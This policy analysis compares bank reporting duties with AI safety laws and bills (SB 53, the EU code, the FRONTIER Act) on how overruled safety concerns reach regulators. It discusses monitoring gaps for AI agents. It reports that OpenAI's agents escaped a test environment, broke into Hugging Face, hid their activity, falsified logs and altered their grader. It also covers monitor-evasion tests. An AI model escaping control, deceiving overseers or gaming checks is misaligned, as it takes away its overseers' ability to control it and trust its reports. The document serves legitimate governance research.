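The number of refusals is also unknown. A supervisor that receives 20 reports a year cannot judge whether that is many or few unless it knows how many serious findings managers have refused to fix. Banks have this information in their risk acceptances and lists of open findings, but they do not normally publish it. Any loss of candour would be even harder to measure, because it would consist of conversations that never happened and findings that auditors never wrote down.

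Counting reports would not show whether a duty limited to overruled concerns works. A regulator could receive no reports because managers fixed every serious defect to avoid one, or because every head of audit was too frightened to send one. The low number of Section 10A reports could also have either explanation. To distinguish between them, a researcher would have to study what happened inside the firms that sent no reports.

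## Who at or around an AI developer must report safety concerns to a government?

AI laws place the duty to report mainly on the company. California requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice have similar duties. A bill before the US Congress would also require outside reviewers to alert the government within 72 hours if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of these rules requires an employee to report a concern that managers have overruled. The Californian and European rules protect some employees who choose to report, but the protection has gaps that matter in disputes like the one at OpenAI in October 2026.

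A second invented case helps to compare the rules. An AI developer uses thousands of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, to write its code. Monitoring software alerts a human when an agent does something forbidden. A safety researcher finds that the software misses 3% of the agents' actions because they run on an older system. She asks for a fix within 60 days. The head of research refuses because the work would delay the next model and nobody has found an agent misbehaving in the unmonitored 3%. This resembles the bank's screening gap, except that the company has no American supervisor whose examiners routinely read its files.

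### California: duties for the company, protection for some staff

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Stricter rules apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders can't always tell which companies are covered, because companies often keep secret how much computation they use. In January 2026, Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for staff at AI companies published that same month, listed Google and Anthropic as well.

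The law requires three kinds of report to the authorities:

- A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.
- If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.

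The monitoring gap is not a critical safety incident. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm: access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death, injury or property damage; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent might be doing this in the unmonitored 3%, but the company would not have seen it and so could not report it.

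The quarterly summary looks more promising, since the gap concerns internal use. But the company only has to summarise its assessments, and the head of research may influence what they cover. If nobody puts the researcher's finding into an assessment, the summary can omit it without being false. SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer releases it or a substantially changed version, so for a model that is never released, the summary may be the only regular account of its risks that the state receives.

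The company's own promises may help her more. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. If the company has promised that software monitors every action the agents take, the 3% gap breaks the law. If it has promised only "appropriate monitoring", the head of research can argue that 97% is appropriate. The framework therefore works rather like a bank's risk appetite. A company that wants few disputes has a reason to write it vaguely.

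### Which employees California protects

SB 53 and California's older whistleblower law protect employees in two tiers. Any employee may report a suspected violation of law, including of SB 53 itself, to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. A smaller group, "covered employees", may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if it breaks no law. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company. Employees in both tiers need reasonable cause to believe what they report.

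Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. The researcher in the monitoring case is probably covered on either reading, but an engineer who came across the same gap while repairing the older system might not be.

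Her larger problem is the definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have caused the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
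- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A safety employee can argue that unmonitored agents might escape control, but she would struggle to estimate how many people that would hurt. A bank's head of audit has an easier task because she can count the payments. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short of the threshold, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The Institute expects the high threshold to discourage reports because an employee cannot know in advance whether she has met it.

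The law doesn't protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour, or outside firms that evaluate models. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, about a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the rest of the law and trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because the employee can seek damages and a court order, and the law shifts the burden of proof towards the company.

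### An internal channel with no second stage

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and violations. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. Every quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its board. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the law but credits it with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

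If the researcher uses this channel in January, she should hear by February what the company has done, and the directors should know of her report by about April. This deals with one weakness of internal escalation, that the person who refused the fix often controls what the board hears. It also creates a record of the dates. But SB 53 in effect creates the first stage of a staged duty without the second. The company has no deadline for fixing the problem, and if it decides to do nothing, the report goes to nobody outside the company.

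An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a higher standard. If five people know about the monitoring gap, the head of research may guess which of them reported it. The employee could then lose her job for a report that the law allowed her to make, and have no claim under SB 53 because she had too little evidence.

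California's law does not oblige employees to report safety concerns, though it tells developers to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities". Its whistleblowing provisions restrict only what a company may do to an employee who discloses. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the responsibility for disclosing catastrophic risks falls on employees instead of companies. By this it means that companies have no duty to disclose a danger before it becomes an incident, which leaves disclosure to employees, who are free to stay silent.

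Requiring employees to report concerns would achieve little in California at present, because no official who would receive the reports has clear power to order a fix. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it does, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks either. By contrast, bank supervisors can order a bank to correct a defect, and the case for a duty to report in banking depends heavily on that power.

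### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires more detailed frameworks. Kodama and Chen find it otherwise quite similar to California's SB 53. The shorter deadline makes no difference to a defect that has not yet caused an incident. The more detailed frameworks might make a difference, because a developer that has to describe its monitoring precisely will find it harder to argue later that a known gap is consistent with the description.

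Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, groups it with the California and New York laws as closely related state statutes that the bill would override.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security section. Meta declined, so it must demonstrate its compliance another way. The code has applied to signatories since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement a year later.

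Signatories must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the Commission. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Grave damage to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

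If the problem remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause and the corrective measures the company has taken or recommends. A regulator can therefore follow a defect until it is repaired, which neither California's 15-day report nor New York's 72-hour report clearly provides for. But the duty begins only after an incident, so the monitoring gap would not qualify until an agent had used it to do damage.

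The code goes further than SB 53 on what happens inside the company. Signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep risk teams independent and adequately resourced, and give those teams incentives to estimate risk correctly. Letting a head of research cut the researcher's bonus for delaying his model would be hard to reconcile with these commitments. They resemble what bank supervisors expect of internal audit, and the AI Office can ask about them even when nothing has gone wrong.

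Signatories also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they acquired while working for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe. This promise is broader than California's protection because it covers people who are not employees and sets no minimum number of deaths. From August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive was also due to give enforceable protection to staff whose contracts are under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report through the AI Office's online whistleblower tool, but if her employer dismissed her for it, she would probably have to rely on the company's promise to the Commission and any protection under American law.

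The EU code does not require safety staff to use the reporting tool. EU rules adopted after the bank BCCI collapsed require banks' external auditors to report what they find to regulators. The EU could have placed a similar duty on the external evaluators whom the code's signatories normally engage for new models. Under the code, evaluators get access to models, time and resources, but it is the company that must report incidents.

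### The federal bill that comes closest to overruled concerns

Congress has been considering protection for AI whistleblowers since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as covering current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect them when they report a security vulnerability that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or an "AI violation", which includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety.

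That definition nearly describes an overruled concern. In the monitoring case, the researcher would need to reasonably believe that the gap was a specific danger and that the head of research had not responded appropriately. She would not have to prove that the gap broke a law or could kill 50 people. His refusal would be part of what she reported, whereas under SB 53 it is only background. The bill would protect her if she reported the concern but would not require her to.

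Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it remained pending in November. The House version, H.R. 3460, has been with the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025. By late November the committee had not held a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act puts a duty on outsiders

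Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess the largest developers. Its duties would grow with the size of the company.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main reporting duties |
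|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also report quarterly on catastrophic risk from internal use, and pay for a yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
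| Very large | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire an IVO to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

An IVO would report at least every six months. Its procedure would bring a refused fix to the government's attention on a fixed timetable. Suppose an IVO learns of the monitoring gap and delivers its assessment on 1 March:

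1. The company and the Under Secretary receive the assessment at the same time. It identifies the gap and recommends a correction.
2. By 15 March the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within seven days of receiving that answer, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the company's response is adequate.
4. By 31 March the company sends the Under Secretary its own report, which must include the IVO's opinion.

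The Under Secretary would know within a month that the company had refused the fix and that a qualified outsider thought the refusal was wrong. Nobody would have to judge whether the refusal was serious enough to report, whereas American external auditors have to decide under Section 10A when a company has taken too long.

The bill is weak on what happens after the report arrives. It penalises a company for failing to answer the IVO or for misleading the Under Secretary, but not for rejecting a recommendation alone. A company that replied that it had considered a recommendation and would not follow it would seem to have complied, unless the refusal also broke its framework or a later regulation. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether the company had made the correction. Stopping the company from using the model would require an emergency order from the Secretary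 of Commerce, who could issue one only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Seventy-two hours, and how a verifier keeps its licence

If an IVO determines that a model lacks acceptable risk mitigation and so poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could carry up to ten years in prison.

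The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, gave the IVO seven days to make a referral to the federal and state attorneys general, and only if the danger came from the company's failure to comply with the section on verification. The July bill sets a shorter deadline, sends the referral to someone who can stop the model, and applies even if the company has broken no rule. All three changes are improvements for a defect like the monitoring gap, which may be lawful.

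Even so, the 72-hour duty would rarely apply to such a gap, because an unmonitored 3% of actions is hard to call a "present or impending" catastrophe when nobody has found anything in it. The duty could apply if the IVO sampled the skipped actions and found agents copying themselves to outside computers. But as with the sanctions gap, the person who refuses the fix also has a reason to resist sampling.

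The bill gives IVOs a strong incentive to put problems in writing. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models that it verified turn out to have unacceptable risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the failure in a report and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure arose because the company didn't carry out that correction. An IVO that noticed the monitoring gap but didn't report it would therefore risk losing its licence.

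This could also encourage IVOs to cry wolf, as Takáts's model predicts for banks that face heavy fines. An IVO that listed 200 weaknesses would be well protected, and the Under Secretary would have to find the dangerous one. The requirement that the recommended correction be adequate limits this somewhat, because a vague warning would not count. IVOs also have a commercial reason to report less, because the bill lets the company choose and hire its IVO, and the company may prefer a less critical one next time. The bill does call for rules on conflicts of interest and gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits.

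An IVO can request records and interview staff, so it could ask the researcher which of her concerns managers had refused to act on, much as a bank examiner could ask a head of audit. The bill does not require her to volunteer that information.

### The missing whistleblower section

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act as introduced, would not protect her if she did answer, because it has no section on retaliation. The June draft had one, which would have let an employee who lost her job for reporting an AI violation get it back, with double back pay, and would have made any contract waiving these rights unenforceable. It covered reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, but did not name IVOs. It also defined an AI violation as a breach of federal law, so a dangerous but lawful gap might not have counted.

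The most likely explanation is procedural. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors split the 269-page draft into separate bills, each for the committee that handles its subject. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, while the whistleblower bill that Obernolte had already introduced is with Education and Workforce. The sponsors may still want both. But Congress could pass only the FRONTIER Act, which would create verifiers who depend on candid staff but would not protect those staff.

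The June draft would also have helped the researcher because its definition of a critical safety incident included "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". She could have argued that a monitor that misses 3% of actions is such a failure, even if no harm followed. The July bill replaced this wording with harm from a catastrophic risk and deception by the model, so a failed control no longer counts by itself.

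An employee could still use one other route in the bill, the confidential channel that the Under Secretary must set up for developers or any "member of the public" to report critical safety incidents. Nothing appears to exclude staff. However, the Under Secretary must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so no one would have to read an employee's report of an incident that her company had concealed.

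### Would these rules have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Whether a developer must report such a breach to a government depends largely on how the law defines an incident.

Under SB 53, loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and the breach does not seem to have caused either. The law's provision on deception might apply, because OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done that summer, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). That would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself and whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as an incident without requiring any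 injury, so under that act OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report the breach.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after the disclosure. It would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a slowdown or shutdown. But it would cover only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast notes that this breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

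None of these bills was law at the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only those state laws that are less strict. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive because it does not clearly fall into any of these categories, but it would protect much less if California no longer had transparency rules whose violations employees could report.

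| Rule | Company | Outside reviewer | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Must report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No duty and no protection | May report; protection depends on her job and the subject |
| EU code of practice (in effect for signatories) | Must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | No duty | May report; signatories promise not to retaliate |
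| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | No duty to report | No duty | May report with protection, as may contractors |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (pending) | Must report incidents within 72 hours | Must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | May report incidents, without protection |

### Who can overrule safety staff inside the companies

Company policies determine what happens before any of these laws apply. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that reviews whether models are safe enough to release. In April 2025, OpenAI told the news site Obsolete that it had consolidated all governance of its safety work under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Rotation brings in fresh views, but a leader who will soon return to an ordinary job under the same executives may be reluctant to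 oppose them.

The group only advises. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published that month, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had comparable arrangements. All three companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed since.

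| 2025 policy | Who makes the final decision | What the board hears | Does a government hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designee, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A board committee on safety can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | No commitment to report rejected advice |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the capability report and the feedback on it before the company proceeds | The company tells the US government if a model needs stronger safeguards than its basic level |
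| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | The framework gives no specific role to a board committee | The company aims to share information if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most likely to ensure that directors hear about a disagreement, because the feedback reaches them without anyone having to complain. OpenAI's directors can reverse a decision but may not learn about it unless they ask. The policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include the possibility of telling a government about a dangerous model, but neither policy treats overruling safety staff as a reason to do so, and each company decides for itself whether its conditions for telling a government have been met. In the monitoring case, the researcher could take her concern to the top of any of these companies and still have no assurance that an outsider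 would hear of it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. On 1 October the company said an internal investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and its safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve humans' ability to monitor its models. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

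Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit evaluator that the company had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face breach. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any and called the stated reasons a pretext. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according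 to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust going "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it agreed with the letter on the need to preserve monitoring, and that it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. They declined to describe the breach, saying they generally keep employment matters private.

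The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and the three have an interest in describing their conduct as harmless. A company can have a sound reason for dismissing someone who has raised safety concerns. That is why the protection matters, since an employer who wants to get rid of a critic will seldom give the criticism as the reason.

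Even if their own account is correct and California law governs their contracts, SB 53 might help them less than one would expect. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with suitable authority, but not disclosures to METR. Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring are a better basis for a claim, but he would need to have had reasonable cause to believe that they revealed a violation of law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A general warning that monitoring is getting harder might not be specific enough. If he met that test, the shifted burden of proof would help him, because OpenAI would have to justify its decision with evidence instead of a short statement.

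The dispute is also relevant to the FRONTIER Act, which would make conversations between safety staff and outside assessors routine at the largest companies. Someone in Korbak's position would then help the company meet its legal duty to give the IVO access to its staff. The company could still accuse him of saying too much, and the bill as introduced has no rule on how much staff may disclose. Banking law is clearer, since a bank that delays an examiner's access to its auditors may face supervisory action.

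A duty to report overruled concerns might not have covered Korbak's warnings. An employee who says that monitoring is getting harder in general has described a problem without proposing a fix for managers to reject. If she finds that agents can evade a particular monitor and managers reject her proposed fix, a regulator could examine that concern.

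## How could the banking duty be adapted to AI developers?

A law could require the head of safety at an AI developer to tell a regulator when executives reject an important fix, much as Canada requires an insurer's actuary to do. The main proposals for AI companies do not go this far. They also have to work without a supervisor who can order a fix, as bank supervisors can. The most workable law would probably require the company to report every safety recommendation that its managers overrule, and require the head of safety to report it personally if the company does not.

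### What existing proposals say about regulators

Schuett wants internal auditors to check whether a developer's tests of its models are reliable and whether it keeps the promises in its safety framework, some of which could oblige it to pause work at great cost. Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction and could delay a release by weeks or months, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett proposes no duty to tell a regulator. The auditor would take a concern to the board, which Schuett considers an advantage because sensitive information would stay inside the company. Schuett thinks regulation may eventually have to require an internal audit function, but the article makes no concrete policy recommendations.

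Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, favour a head of audit employed by the company who can bring in outside specialists, because the most sensitive material can then stay with the company's own staff. The auditors would examine escalation routes and executives' powers to override safety decisions. A launch without the required safety approval could prompt an unscheduled review, which comes close to covering an overruled concern. But such a review takes six to eight weeks and major models appear about every 110 days, so its findings could easily arrive after the launch. The auditors would report to the board and have no duty to report to anyone else. The paper mentions regulators only as readers who may gain confidence from the audits.

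*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) is a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. It recommends that staff be able to report confidentially and anonymously to attorneys general, government agencies and members of Congress. The agencies would need technical experts and deadlines for replying. Its proposals would protect people who report, but would not require anyone to report.

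Ganz and Koch also describe a legal problem for safety researchers, who raise concerns as a routine part of their work. Lawyers call this "duty speech", and American states do not consistently protect it. An employer can argue that a researcher who reported a dangerous result was merely doing her job and so was not a whistleblower. A duty to report could make this problem worse, because it would make every report part of somebody's job. A law that creates the duty would therefore have to protect duty speech explicitly.

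Two other proposals would send some unresolved concerns to a government, but neither places the duty on staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss outside evaluators who work in a developer's offices with access like an employee's. The evaluators would take a serious concern first to a senior safety employee and then to the board. As the practice matures, they would also go to a government body if the company had not dealt with the concern. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers describe their risk management to governments, including any procedures that "were not effective or were not adopted". On a generous reading, that would include a fix that safety staff proposed and executives rejected. But the company would write the description, and Kolt and colleagues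 do not say that a rejection should trigger one.

### What banks have that AI developers lack

A bank's head of audit who tells a regulator that the bank refused to fix a problem relies on institutions that took decades to build. Most of these institutions are new or missing at AI developers.

| Condition | Banks | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent supervisor with inspectors | The OCC keeps examiners on site at US banks with more than $500 billion in assets | No American equivalent; companies have invited evaluators in for short visits |
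| Agreed control standards | The IIA's standards and supervisors' handbooks | Each company writes its own safety framework; methods for auditing it barely exist |
| Approved post-holders | In Ireland, the central bank approves heads of audit, risk and compliance | The company alone chooses its head of safety |
| Professional body | The IIA sets standards for auditors everywhere | Safety researchers have no equivalent |
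| Secure channel | Examiners already read confidential audit files | The EU's AI Office has a reporting tool; American channels are new and untested |

The supervisor matters most in adapting the duty. Charnock and colleagues describe two early visits by outside evaluators. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public report describes no formal procedure for responding if Anthropic refused to act. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic has promised to make that access permanent.

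Even with permanent access, an evaluator would still lack powers and protections that a bank supervisor has. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, list what Anthropic's plan leaves out: pay that the company does not control, a series of escalating warnings and orders that everyone knows in advance, and a power to act as the last step. They suggest that a contract could supply these before a law does. New York's banks set an encouraging precedent before the country had a central bank, when they agreed among themselves to let their clearing house inspect them and expel any that failed inspection. But the clearing house could threaten to withhold services that a bank needed every day, and an AI evaluator has nothing comparable to withhold. Supervisors may also leave their powers unused. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used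 its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Standards and professional bodies also matter because they allow a head of audit who objects to a decision to accept a risk to cite a standard that her chief executive did not write and cannot change. A head of safety at an AI developer can cite only the company's own framework, which its executives may revise next month, or her own scientific judgement, which they may not share.

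Approved posts would be the easiest condition to create. A law could require each large developer to name a head of safety and to tell an authority before removing that person, as China requires for heads of compliance at securities firms. Building insiders' trust in the regulator would take longer. Preliminary survey results in AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* suggest that very few insiders at AI companies expect the government to handle a report quickly and knowledgeably. One insider said they would not try to contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency, which a legal duty would at least specify.

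### How the nuclear industry reports defects

American nuclear rules deal with something closer to a faulty AI monitor than most financial rules do, such as a valve or a control system that may not work when a reactor needs it. Part 21 of the nuclear regulations, set out in eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), covers companies that build, run or supply nuclear facilities. (Operators of licensed power plants can meet it through their ordinary event reports, so it matters most for suppliers.)

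The duty falls personally on directors and "responsible officers", meaning a president, vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the work. The engineer who finds the defect has no duty to notify the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Her finding reaches the NRC on a fixed timetable, given in eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*:

1. The clock starts when someone completes the document that first identifies a departure from the technical requirements.
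2. The company has 60 days to evaluate whether the departure could create a "substantial safety hazard" if nobody corrected it. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report by day 60.
3. If the evaluation finds a reportable defect, the company must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days.
4. That person must notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30. The report must say what the company is doing about the defect, who is responsible and how long the work will take.

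An officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, unless the NRC's separate rules on deliberate misconduct already cover the company. Wilful violations can also be crimes. The officer may ask someone else to send the notice but remains responsible for it. The notification rule excuses only an officer who knows that the NRC has already received written notice of the defect.

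Several of these features would suit AI. A substantial safety hazard is a loss of safety function that causes "a major reduction in the degree of protection" for the public, so nobody has to estimate how many people a defect might kill, whereas California's SB 53 in effect requires that estimate. The company judges the defect as if it will stay uncorrected, so it must still report a defect that it promises to repair later. The interim report allows for unfinished science, because the regulator learns of a possible defect before the company has finished evaluating it. The company must also keep every evaluation for five years, including those that found nothing to report, so an officer who decides that a defect is harmless leaves a record that NRC inspectors may read.

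Part 21 also has weaknesses that an AI law should not copy. It defines a departure by reference to written technical requirements, and many AI safety controls have none. A company can delay the deadline by leaving the document that first identifies the problem unfinished. The duty to report falls on the executives most likely to have rejected the fix, and they may influence the evaluation that determines whether they must report.

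Part 21's timetable is also too slow. If an engineer documents a defect on 1 March, the NRC may not hear of it until about 9 May. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A 60-day evaluation that began in mid-May would have ended in mid-July, so a rule copied from Part 21 might have done little to speed things up.

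### A launch with a faulty monitor

In the earlier monitoring case, the software did not cover 3% of the agents' actions. Suppose instead that it covers every action but fails to detect some harmful ones. The company plans to launch a new agent on Wednesday 10 March. On Monday 1 March, the safety team finishes a test in which it planted 1,000 harmful actions, such as copying passwords or deleting logs, among ordinary ones. The monitor missed 120 of them, or 12%. The head of safety recommends delaying the launch by four weeks to improve the monitor until it misses fewer than 20 of the 1,000. On Wednesday 3 March, the chief executive and his colleagues approve the launch for 10 March anyway.

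The chief executive and the head of safety accept the figure of 120 but disagree about what it means. The chief executive says that the researchers wrote the planted actions to evade the monitor, while real agents have no such aim. The head of safety replies that some agents have hidden what they did, and that later ones may be better at it than her team. If the agents take two million actions a day and one in a million is harmful, the monitor will miss about seven harmful actions in the four weeks she wants for repairs. If only one in 100 million is harmful, the chance that it will miss any is roughly one in 15. Nobody knows which rate is right, because the monitor is the main tool for measuring it.

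Banks rarely dispute whether a failure occurred, since a payment either went through the screening software or did not. If an AI developer's duty to report depended on whether a danger was serious, its chief executive could honestly say it was not, and an authority would struggle to prove him wrong. The trigger should therefore be something both sides accept, such as a test result below a pass mark. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a practice from medical trials, in which researchers write down what will count as success before they see the data. If a company had written in January that its monitor must miss fewer than 20 in 1,000, nobody could argue in March about whether missing 120 was a failure.

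Companies would then have a reason to choose lenient pass marks or easy tests. An inspector could ask how the team wrote the planted actions, and an authority could eventually set minimum tests. The test also needs records that the agents cannot alter. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that during the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, agents falsified their activity logs and changed the program that was grading them.

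Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than they seem. The authority needs to know the monitor's miss rate, the kinds of action it missed, what the head of safety recommended and who rejected the recommendation, but not the model's weights or design. Kolt and colleagues likewise suggest that commercially sensitive details go only to government, if anywhere. The list of missed actions is more sensitive than the company's designs, because an attacker or an AI agent could read it to learn what the monitor will miss. The company could send a short notice and keep the list in its own offices for inspectors to read. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can see such material under stronger physical security on site than remotely.

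Speed is a harder problem. The company in this case has nine days between the test result and the launch, so any useful deadline has to count back from the launch as well as forward from the discovery. The duty also has to treat internal use as a launch. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab whose executive safety team can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. If the duty covered only public releases, agents could work inside such a lab for months without triggering the deadline.

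### Three ways to write the duty

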